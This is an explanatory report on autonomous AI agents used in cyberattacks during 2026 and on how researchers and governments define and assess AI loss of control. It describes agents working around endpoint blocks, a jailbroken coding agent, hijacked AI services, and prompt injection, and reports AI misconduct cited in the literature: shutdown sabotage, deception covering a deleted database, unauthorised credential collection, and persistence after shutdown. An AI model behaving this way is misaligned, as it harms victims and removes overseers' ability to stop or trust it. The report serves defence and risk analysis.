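The agent entered through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, a system for running phone services. Cisco had fixed the flaw in August, but Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* reports that CISA did not list it as under active attack until 10 November. An organisation that waited for this listing before patching would have been too late.

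Once inside, the agent used a flaw from 2020 to take full control of a machine connected to several internal networks, and another from 2013 to gain a second foothold. Better network segmentation would have made the first machine less useful to the agent, even with the 2020 flaw unpatched.

The provider's endpoint security software blocked one attempt to exploit a Linux flaw, and the agent changed its approach without asking the operator. When its tunnelling tool, a program that relays traffic through one machine to reach others, was also blocked, the agent wrote a replacement. In the Akira attack, people made the equivalent decision to move from a protected server to a webcam, whereas this agent could continue while its operator was away.

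Malbear says the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of accounts. The evidence for other claims is weaker because they come from the agent's own reports. The agent reported reaching subscribers' billing records, about 80 backups from a system that monitors the provider's customers, and a patient database that still had its default password. Malbear says the database held millions of records.

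Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear's post does not establish whether any victim confirmed these claims, how much data left the network or whether all 13 organisations suffered a breach. Știrile ProTV treats all 13 as compromised, which this evidence does not support. There is good reason for caution, because the 2025 campaign included false results and the points an agent awards itself are poor evidence of its success.

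### A hundred websites for about $5,000

A larger campaign was discovered because its operator had also left systems exposed. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen installations of Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents working on a shared problem. Criminals were using the installations and had left them open to the internet, so he could watch the attacks as they happened.

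The busiest operator, a Chinese speaker, began on 25 September 2026. According to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report, the operator outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents attacked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the attacker wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which they could later use to steal money.

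By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and compromised more than 100, or about one in twelve. Fagerland estimated that they had used $5,000 worth of tokens, which works out to about $50 per compromised site and $4 per site tried. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) cites similar averages from NorForge's report: about $5 per task, including failures, and a success rate of about 10 per cent across the groups it studied.

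One person could not have carried out the campaign by hand. A successful intrusion took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them, one after another, would take 2,300 hours. The campaign had lasted only about three weeks, or 500 hours, so on average at least four or five of the successful attacks must have been under way at any time, in addition to the failed ones.

The $50 is an estimate of token costs alone, excluding servers, the operator's time and the work of turning access into money. It also counts every compromised site equally, although some were worth little. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the attackers had reached a separate site containing only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the attacker stole.

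Defending against these attacks probably costs much more than carrying them out. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) points out that a company has to work out which reported weaknesses are real, decide what to fix first, install patches and check that nothing else has broken. The company has to pay for much of this work even if every attack fails.

The agents did more than try known flaws. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported using a subtle flaw in the panel to run commands on the server. Keeping the panel off the public internet would have blocked this route, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

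### Agents that run on other people's models

Some attackers avoid even the cost of tokens by hijacking someone else's AI service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to do this. They used a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent was looking for such services to send its own queries to. Their owners would pay for the computing, and the attackers would be harder to identify or ban.

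The instructions gave the agent about 74 tools and allowed it up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The tools were for finding targets, exploiting vulnerabilities, stealing credentials, installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting systems the agent had lost. Symantec's honeypot never executed them, so the capture does not show whether the agent could complete an attack. The developer set the limit of 100,000 actions, but nobody has shown that the agent could work coherently for that long.

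Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker using a hijacked AI service to direct a similar agent at a real French online shop. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. At ten seconds per step, 2,000 steps would take less than six hours.

Victims of such hijacking can lose far more than the Cairn operator spent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled cases where fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million. Criminals resell the stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. An office that pays for AI services by use can limit this loss by capping spending and cancelling leaked credentials.

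### From a patch to an attack without a person

In September 2026, Google's threat researchers had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Their next report, on 16 November, described attackers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

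The evidence came from a server an attacker had left exposed. It ran a system called exploit_agent, which compared popular web applications before and after each patch, identified what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

Google's claim covers only the stages from the release of a patch to the attack. People had still built the system and connected it to language models. The same server also held stolen data, but the automated exploits may not have obtained it, because the attacker had other tools there.

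Patches suit this kind of automation because they narrow the search for a flaw to exploit. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that an attacker can concentrate on the changed code, release notes and published research, whereas finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader analysis. A patch therefore helps attackers against organisations that have not yet installed it.

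An example from August involves PaperCut, which many offices use to manage printing. Attackers had begun exploiting two of its flaws in combination. According to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*, researchers using AI had working exploits within a day. Four days later, an attacker who had probably used AI launched exploits against hundreds of organisations. On 31 August, GreyNoise recorded a probably Russian-speaking attacker using AI to develop, test and use PaperCut exploits. A monthly patching schedule would have been too slow for many of these offices.

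### How much people still do

A smaller case shows that an attacker can have an AI agent run an attack as well as break in. In March and April 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to control eight computers in a dental clinic and gain access to its patient database. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), citing an analysis by the security company TrendAI, reports that the criminal wrote 11 per cent of the text in the logs. Gemini wrote the rest, and did all the coding and 90 per cent of the troubleshooting.

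When firewalls and antivirus software began blocking the connections to the clinic's computers, the criminal told the agent to study a migration guide it had helped prepare. The agent set up a replacement server in six minutes and fixed the errors that came up.

| Case | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Supervised the attacks and checked the results | 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate |
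| Dental clinic, spring 2026 | Stated goals throughout more than 200 sessions | All the coding and commands |
| Cairn campaign, autumn 2026 | Wrote a short instruction on tactics | Looked for weaknesses and broke in |
| Operation Snowball, 2026 | Set targets, limits and new goals | Carried out the intrusion and worked around blocks |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Built the system and connected it to models | Turned patches into exploits and launched them |

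These cases suggest that attackers supervised their agents less over time. In 2025, people supervised the agent and checked its findings. By the autumn of 2026, one operator could start attacks on hundreds of sites with a few lines of text, and another could leave an agent inside a network between short messages. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned and found that attacks were becoming more autonomous and that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages. The cases do not form a measured trend, because TrendAI counted text, Anthropic estimated a share of tactical work, and NorForge reported the length of an instruction.

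Handing attacks to an AI agent does not always work. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker whose DeepSeek agent picked targets, found exploit tools and launched attacks by itself. The only attacks confirmed to have had an effect were ones the attacker carried out by hand.

The new tools also let people carry out attacks they could not have managed before. The FBI warned in November that ARTEX, a free agent platform for testing security, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Unskilled attackers with agents may therefore target small offices that skilled attackers would not have spent time on.

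### What this means for an office network

Most of the weaknesses in these cases were familiar. Snowball's agent used flaws that already had fixes and reported finding a default password, and the Cairn agents found a control panel that did not need to be public. An office can remove such weaknesses without any special defence against AI. In Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, Fagerland recommends that companies use agents to test everything they have on the internet, as attackers do. The tokens would cost only around $5 a task, but someone would still have to check the findings and fix the weaknesses.

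Responders have less time than they are used to. In one case that Mandiant investigated, an attacker used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. OKDIARIO, citing the security company Kaspersky, reports that attackers used an agent platform against schools and colleges in Africa and Latin America, establishing themselves in two minutes and taking over the network in three to four days. At that speed, an office that leaves Friday's alerts until Monday could lose most of the time it has before a takeover.

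Blocking an attack does not necessarily end the intrusion. Endpoint security stopped one of the Snowball agent's attempts, but the agent still had access and tried something else. At the dental clinic, blocking the connections gave the criminal a reason to build a new server, while the clinic's computers remained infected. Staff who see a blocked attack on an internal machine should investigate how the attacker reached it, disconnect the affected machines and replace any credentials stored on them.

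The agents' activity may let defenders notice them. Google found that attackers' current agent platforms "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Malbear recommends watching internal traffic for tunnelling. In the dental clinic, each infected computer contacted the criminal's server every five seconds after the move. Even a small office could look for a computer that contacts an unfamiliar address at such regular intervals.

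This advantage may be smaller than the known cases suggest. Researchers found Snowball, the Cairn campaign and exploit_agent because the attackers had left their own systems open, so more careful attackers may have gone undetected. Google also expects agents to become stealthier. In Mandiant's six-hour case, the attacker worked from a victim's cloud account, and the traffic reached other organisations from a legitimate address.

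Snowball also exposed a risk that a small firm cannot remove by itself. The agent entered the telecoms provider's network, then attacked the 13 organisations that relied on the provider to host their systems. A small firm can ask its provider how quickly it installs patches and whether it separates customers from each other. It can also change default passwords on its own databases and keep a backup with someone else.

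### When delegation would become loss of control

Snowball's operator could tell the agent to stop, and Pham said the agent was not rogue, because it did what the operator had set it to do. Long gaps between messages are not in themselves a loss of control.

If the operator stopped watching, the agent might finish its current goal and wait. The campaign would become a loss of control only if the agent continued without new orders and attempts to stop it failed. This could begin by accident, for example if the police arrested the operator or the operator lost the password to the server running the agent. Even then, the company that rented out the server or hosted the model could cut the agent off if it identified the account.

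The agent that Symantec captured would be harder to stop in this way. If it could switch between hijacked AI services, cancelling one stolen credential would leave it with others. It could also reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned. It was allowed up to 100,000 actions, so it would not need its operator's attention for days. It still depended on services whose owners could shut them down, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues tested in the laboratory could install its own model on suitable machines. None of the attackers in these campaigns is known to have used an agent with that ability.

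An inattentive operator could have lost control of Cairn's agents to another person. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that the exposed panels displayed controls for stopping attacks, restarting old ones and sending agents to different targets. NorForge did not test whether these controls worked without permission. If they did, a stranger could have redirected the agents, possibly without the original operator noticing. The agents would still have been under human control, but a victim who traced the attack to the original operator might have found someone who could no longer stop it.

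## How the risk literature defines and analyses loss of control

California's attorney general counts at least 80 losses of control in OpenAI's internal tests. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the count would probably be zero, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. The definition matters because governments now use the term in rules for developers. According to Stix and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models should report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists it as a risk to assess and reduce.

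### Whether control can be regained

Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control from laws, research papers and expert statements and found no consensus. Four documents from 2025 show the main disagreement. They include the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries; the Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research; and a report on preparing for emergencies by RAND, an American research organisation.

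| Document | What has gone wrong | Whether people can regain control |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possibly |
| RAND's emergency-preparedness report | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results | Not stated |
| International AI Safety Report | One or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control | No clear way to do so |
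| Singapore Consensus | Advanced systems, such as artificial general intelligence, operate outside human control | No clear way to do so |

In the PocketOS accident, an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The EU code's definition, read literally, covers this accident because the people using the agent could not reliably direct it. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because nothing prevented them from stopping the agent afterwards. RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight failed and the result was unintended, but the definition leaves open how long the failure has to last.

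Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU code was meant to include such accidents. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One company's lost database would not meet either condition. Their interpretation is reasonable, but a regulator could still apply the literal wording. The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" is also vague, because it may or may not cover software that would take months of expensive work to remove.

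Definitions also differ on how capable the AI system has to be. Some researchers use the term only for systems more intelligent than humans, which would exclude every incident of 2025 and 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that the International AI Safety Report separates active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, the AI system undermines people's control, while in a passive loss, people stop supervising the system in any meaningful way. An administrator who approves all of an agent's requests without reading them has begun a passive loss, even if the agent never resists. Under the working definition, control is not yet lost, because the administrator could still stop the agent.

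### Apollo Research's three degrees

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a web summary of the report by Stix and colleagues, warns that using one term for every failure could lead people to overreact to minor accidents and prepare poorly for serious crises. To separate these cases, the researchers reviewed 130 works for detailed scenarios of how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They found 40 that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost.

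The researchers placed the 12 on a chart by severity and persistence. Severity measures how many people are affected and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to stop the AI system from causing more harm and to interrupt harm already under way. The researchers compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls. Persistence does not include repairing the damage, which would be like standing the fallen dominoes back up.

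| Scenario | Estimated cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The thefts total $2 billion to $5 billion |
| An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults |
| AI systems running power grids cause blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5 to 15 per cent of EU and US demand goes unmet for three months |
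| A security system locks out human administrators | $13.3 trillion | The damage resembles a severe hurricane hitting the whole United States |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | The damage resembles that of Covid-19 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | An average of two estimates, one of them total world wealth |

The lowest degree, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Stix and colleagues set its upper limit at about $1.4 billion in losses. They based this on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. They do not count a deviation as loss of control, although some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

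Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can eventually contain it, but only with difficulty and a lot of resources. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The four extinction scenarios are strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible.

The method's largest weakness is that the researchers used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the chart cannot show a disaster that ends quickly, or software that does little damage but is very hard to remove, such as an office agent that keeps changing door permissions despite every attempt to shut it out. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research.

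Their argument for excluding small events is also partly circular. They concluded that the term does not refer to such events because they found no concrete scenario below $1.4 billion. But they had selected works about future AI progress and its threats, whose writers had little reason to describe a small event such as a deleted database. The sample is narrow as well, because half of the 12 scenarios come from two works.

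The estimates are rough. The hurricane comparison ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. One of the two extinction estimates is $600 trillion, based on $50,000 per life, which implies 12 billion lives, but the researchers assume a world population of 8 billion when estimating the cost of a pandemic. In the blackout calculation, they give the lower limit as $0.82 billion, but their own figures produce $820 billion, which they must have used to calculate the average.

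Cost also does not measure how much control people have lost. The email assistant counts as bounded loss of control because it does a small harm to millions of people, even though its makers could presumably switch it off. The researchers acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are approximate.

### Three cases graded

The scheme does not grade the Stryker wipe itself, because people ordered it, but it can be applied to a company's own agent that did the same thing. The only public estimate of lost business, a $317 million shortfall against sales forecasts, is well below the $1.4 billion threshold, so the event would be a deviation. However, that figure leaves out repairs, and a different threshold could change the grade. The same US assessment set a limit of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and Stryker's factories stopped for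 almost three weeks. "Easy to contain" is also a poor description of a wipe that lasted three hours and erased some 80,000 devices.

Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm did no damage outside the experiment, so by cost it is a deviation. It is much harder to predict how the worm would be graded after a release. NotPetya caused losses of perhaps $10 billion, so a worm can exceed the threshold. One that ran its own language model could also be harder to remove. But it might instead spread slowly through a few neglected networks and cost very little, which would give it high persistence and low severity, the combination that the chart cannot show.

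The attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation too. The known costs are the repairs at two companies, but nobody has published a total that includes the other organisations OpenAI's agents reached. The classification is again uncertain because OpenAI may not have fully contained the model. It found one version still running days after it believed it had shut down every version.

All three incidents therefore receive the lowest grade when judged by cost alone. An organisation that used the scheme to decide which incidents deserved attention might ignore the one in which the developer knew least about what its agents were doing.

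### What an office agent should be able to reach

Stix and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the risk without predicting how capable a model is. They suggest examining the agent's deployment context (its task and environment), and then its affordances and permissions. For example, the task might be to unlock an office's meeting rooms, heat them before use and show bookings on the screens outside.

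The first question is whether a failure could have severe consequences or spread faster than people could respond. The researchers treat this as likely in critical infrastructure, military use and AI research. An ordinary office is less dangerous, but in a hospital the same agent might control the doors to a drug storeroom. Even in an office, the agent could cause a chain of failures. If it set the server room's cooling to the wrong temperature, the servers could shut down, including the one that records who enters the building.

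The office then lists everything the agent could use and removes whatever the task does not require.

| System | Access the agent needs | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Door locks | Unlocking meeting rooms during booked hours | Outside doors, the server room and the list of people allowed in |
| Heating | Setting meeting-room temperatures within a fixed range | Server-room cooling and temperature alarms |
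| Screens | Showing the room, the time and whether it is free | Web pages, cameras and microphones |
| Calendar | Reading times and room numbers | Titles, guest lists and attachments |

The office agent does not need the open internet for any of this. The researchers conclude the same about their own example, an agent that manages an inbox. They also let it archive emails but not delete them, because archiving clears the inbox and the user can undo it. Similarly, the office agent could suggest a change to someone's door access and leave an administrator to make it.

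Their example leaves out attackers who plant instructions in emails. Limiting the office agent to times and room numbers also keeps out most text an attacker could plant in an invitation.

The office should repeat the review whenever it replaces the model or connects something new. It also has to decide whether the agent may ask for more access. Such requests could be useful, but a tired employee might grant them without thinking. Stix and colleagues expect future systems to become better at persuading people, and they expect competition to push organisations to give agents broader access. An office manager who has to unlock the front door for every late visitor will eventually want the agent to do it.

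### Hazard analysis of the same agent

An organisation that limits access still needs to know whether people would notice a failure and be able to stop it. Barrett and colleagues address this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers developed for safety-critical industries. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so an accident happens when a system leaves the limits that someone was supposed to keep it within. This can happen even when every part works as designed, as the devices at Stryker did when they carried out the wipe command.

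The analysis has four steps. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, such as a theft, and which conditions could lead to them, such as an unlocked outside door at night. The analyst then draws the system as a control loop, in which a controller directs a process through control actions and learns what is happening through feedback. In the version that Barrett and colleagues study, the controller is a person and the AI system is part of the process. For the office agent, the controller is the building manager, whose control actions include setting its opening hours, pausing it and cancelling its credential. The feedback includes door sensors, temperature readings and the agent's reports.

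The analyst then asks how each control action could become unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command that pauses the agent:

- The manager does not pause it when necessary, because its report lists an open door as locked.
- The manager pauses it unnecessarily after a false alarm, and staff cannot get into a meeting room.
- The manager pauses it at the wrong time, at nine in the morning, when it unlocked the door at two.
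- The pause lasts for the wrong length of time, and the agent resumes before anyone has found the fault.

Barrett and colleagues expect the last two to be especially difficult with AI, because an agent can act much faster than a person can respond.

The final step is to find out why each failure could happen. The manager may have a false picture of the system, the instructions may be out of date, or the command may never reach the lock. Remedies in the office include a door sensor that reports directly to the manager, who then doesn't have to rely only on the agent's account, and a lock that a guard can close by hand. Doors should also open from the inside whatever the agent does, since a pause during a fire must not trap anyone.

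OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June shows why analysts have to examine the controller as well as the agent. Feedback arrived in time, but the staff who received it saw no need to stop the run, so better sensors alone would not have changed their decision.

Barrett and colleagues add causes of loss of control that are specific to AI. A company may depend on an agent too much to switch it off, or the agent may obey only commands that do not conflict with its goals. In either case, a rule to press the stop button may not work.

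Barrett and colleagues apply STPA only to a simple control loop, which excludes multiple interacting agents, malicious people and controllers that themselves use AI. Their analysis would therefore miss the message board through which OpenAI's agents organised, and the stranger who sends a calendar invitation. They did not compare STPA with other methods and do not claim that it finds every hazard. They also leave open whether it can be applied to systems much more intelligent than people. Designers might at least learn from it that there is no effective way to control a proposed system, which would be a reason not to build it.

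### Seven warning signs

An organisation also needs to know, before it loses control, which behaviour should worry it. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies tried to anticipate attacks by listing in advance the behaviour that would suggest a threat, then looking for documented cases of it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow this method in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and propose seven warning signs.

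| Warning sign | What it means | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Models acted differently when they recognised a test |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Models learned to target susceptible users, even when these were only 2 per cent of the total |
| Deception | Giving people false beliefs | A coding agent invented more than 4,000 user records after deleting a live database |
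| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what was allowed | No case with this label |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere | An agent trained to collect a coin ran to the end of the level instead |
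| Drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | User ratings may reward persuasive answers over truthful ones |

The evidence is uneven. The shutdown result came from a controlled experiment, and clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, but some models still did it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-written files. People write insecure code too, so these flaws are weak evidence about a model's goals.

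They state that all seven signs have already appeared, yet none of their cases is labelled as unauthorised resource acquisition. The attack on Hugging Face five months later fits that label closely, because the agents collected credentials that had nothing to do with their tasks. Unauthorised resource acquisition may be the most useful of the seven signs for an office, because an administrator can see that an agent has requested new permissions or connected to an unfamiliar machine, but not whether it is scheming.

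The coding agent that invented user records also falsely claimed that the deletion could not be reversed, which delayed the recovery. Two approaches reach different but sound judgements of this incident. Stix and colleagues measure the harm done and class the incident as a deviation, since it caused little damage and was easy to stop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues look for behaviour that could cause more harm in a system with greater access, and find three warning signs.

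The warning signs are used to rate loss of control on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

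The scale is difficult to apply. The Hugging Face attack involved unauthorised access, altered records and real damage, which suggests level 4. But a single attack is not "widespread", and it is unclear from the wording whether a case must meet every listed condition, so an assessor could defend level 2 or 3. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on the current level.

### Emergency response beyond one organisation

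A single office can cancel an agent's credential or disconnect a machine, but it has no authority over copies on other companies' networks. Stix and colleagues therefore call for broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and they cite RAND's emergency-preparedness report as related work.

Without such a plan, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to discover that they were investigating the same attack. A shared emergency contact and a duty to report a missing or misbehaving agent might have shortened that delay, though they would not have fixed any security flaw.

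Governments may be no better prepared. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, and found a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at large scale and may act faster than people can respond. Officials would then have to make decisions they had never rehearsed.

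The most drastic responses would themselves do great damage. Closing data centres or disconnecting national networks might stop software that had spread widely, but it would also stop the hospitals, banks and shops that rely on them. In one of the 12 scenarios, people shut down an automated production network that has escaped their control, causing decades of economic disruption. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost at $16.7 trillion, assuming that world output falls by 15 per cent, as it did in the first three years of the Great Depression. They regard this estimate as conservative.

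Such disruption makes a shutdown hard to time. Early in an incident, a shutdown would do less harm, but the evidence is weak, so officials risk disrupting an economy over a false alarm. By the time the danger is obvious, more services may depend on the affected systems, and more copies of the software may exist. Small measures agreed in advance, such as isolating one provider's customers or suspending one model, would let officials act sooner than a plan that began with shutting down the whole internet.

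### From one office to a wider catastrophe

Some catastrophic scenarios start in ways that resemble an office intrusion. In one that Stix and colleagues took from Barnett and Gillen, an AI system finds security flaws, escapes, copies itself to data centres around the world and then helps terrorist groups make biological weapons. In another, by Shah and colleagues, copies of a programming system break into other computers and steal billions of dollars. Several things would have to happen for an office compromise to grow into something like this.

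The software would first have to spread between organisations. This has already happened on a limited scale. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity, and a malicious package from one of Anthropic's agents ran on 15 outside systems. The software could also spread through suppliers, as NotPetya did.

Software that spreads needs only enough badly defended networks, and surveys of office equipment suggest that there are many. Sceptics can reply that it would stop at the first competent defender, because these agents mostly used familiar weaknesses, according to Akamai, and success on a simulated network proves little about well-protected organisations, according to the NCSC's Peter Haigh. This reply is persuasive about any particular target but weaker about how far the software could spread in total.

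The software would also need lasting computing power. Guan and colleagues' worm could usually set up its own model on a suitable machine, and criminals have tried to run agents on hijacked AI services. But in the main runs the worm did not have to supply its own computing power, and it used a small model. The most capable models need far more hardware and run on their developers' servers. Owners may also notice if an expensive processor slows down or the bill for a hijacked service jumps.

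Stix and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether an AI system must be able to copy itself before it poses this kind of risk. A system that stayed on its developer's own servers, with access to many customers and plenty of legitimate computing power, would not need to steal any.

Next, the software would have to resist removal. The laboratory worm sometimes arranged to restart after someone had stopped it, and OpenAI's later agents regained access through what earlier ones had left behind. In the scenario of the security system that locks out administrators, the software goes further and hides in backups and device firmware.

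No known incident has come close to that. OpenAI's agents are not known to have resisted the shutdown of their runs, and nobody has shown that the laboratory worm could survive a coordinated clean-up. The software would be hardest to remove if it were useful, because a company that can rebuild an infected file server over a weekend might still hesitate to switch off a system that ran its deliveries.

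Finally, the software would need a way to cause catastrophic harm. In the scenarios, the damage comes from weapons, power grids, armies or disease, and an office's doors, printers and payroll could not cause harm on that scale. The office would matter mainly as a source of credentials, money and computing power, or as a supplier through which the software could reach more dangerous systems. This step has the least evidence. Even NotPetya did less than a thousandth of the damage in the biological-weapons scenario.

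A chain of uncertain steps can be much less likely than any one of them. As an illustration, if each of the four steps had a one in two chance of following from the last, the whole chain would have about a 6 per cent chance. At one in ten, it would have a one in 10,000 chance. This is why people who agree about the office incidents can disagree widely about catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues also describe another route, a gradual loss of control in which society comes to depend on AI systems and small failures accumulate, with no break-in or escape.

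### Claims about likelihood without probabilities

Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely any scenario is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make it a national priority, but they do not present 5 per cent as an estimate. Writing in February 2026, they also concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The later attack on Hugging Face supplied evidence about unauthorised behaviour, but not about a permanent loss of control.

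Stix and colleagues give no numbers, but they expect AI systems eventually to have enough ability and access to cause a bounded or strict loss of control if something goes wrong. They call this condition a state of vulnerability. The trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction, as when an early language model responded to a rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". Because nobody can rule out every malfunction, they consider it highly unlikely that society would avoid such a threat forever, and they describe each deployment as a gamble.

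The conclusion that a loss of control will eventually happen depends on how the yearly odds change. With a constant 1 per cent chance each year, the chance of at least one such event within a century would be about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total chance would never exceed 2 per cent. The conclusion therefore holds only if safeguards fail to improve quickly enough. Stix and colleagues doubt that safeguards will keep up, because they expect developers to keep making systems more capable while competition leads organisations to give those systems more access. They still think that strong, constantly updated defences could in theory prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

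## Government guidance on AI agents and the defences it calls for

The chance of a serious loss of control depends partly on how quickly safeguards improve, and governments have begun to advise organisations on which to adopt. On 1 May 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published its first joint guidance on AI agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the alliance's security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Most of the defences they recommend predate AI agents, but organisations now also have to apply them to software they have deliberately given a login.

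### Who the guidance is for

The joint guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices. About 60 are in the sections on deploying and operating agents, which are the most relevant to an office that buys an agent. The agencies do not rank the practices, so a firm of two hundred people has to decide where to begin.

None of the practices is compulsory. The agencies describe their advice as general, and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency that co-wrote it, only encourages organisations to follow it. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises clients, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), to keep records of how they reduced the risk and to expect growing pressure to comply.

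After test agents attacked real organisations that summer, Britain's NCSC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued more advice, all of it voluntary.

| Guidance, 2026 | Main audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, 1 May | Developers, sellers and users of agents | Risks of agents and how to reduce them |
| NCSC, 20 August | Organisations whose agents have a lot of autonomy | Confining, watching and stopping an agent |
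| NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October | Organisations that train or test agents | Preparing for and handling incidents |
| NIST, 27 October | Organisations that use agents, and bodies that write technical standards | Agents' identities and permissions |
| NCSC, 24 November | Organisations with systems on the internet | Resisting automated attack tools |

The NCSC intends to replace its August advice with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The American documents use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because a recent executive order requires the term.

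The October practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, even though an attacker gave the instruction. The definition therefore covers only agents that exceed their task on their own. The operator may still be able to stop such an agent, so a control incident is not necessarily a loss of control under the working definition. An office that used the American definition to decide when to raise the alarm would also need a procedure for prompt injection, because an agent following an attacker's instructions can also unlock doors.

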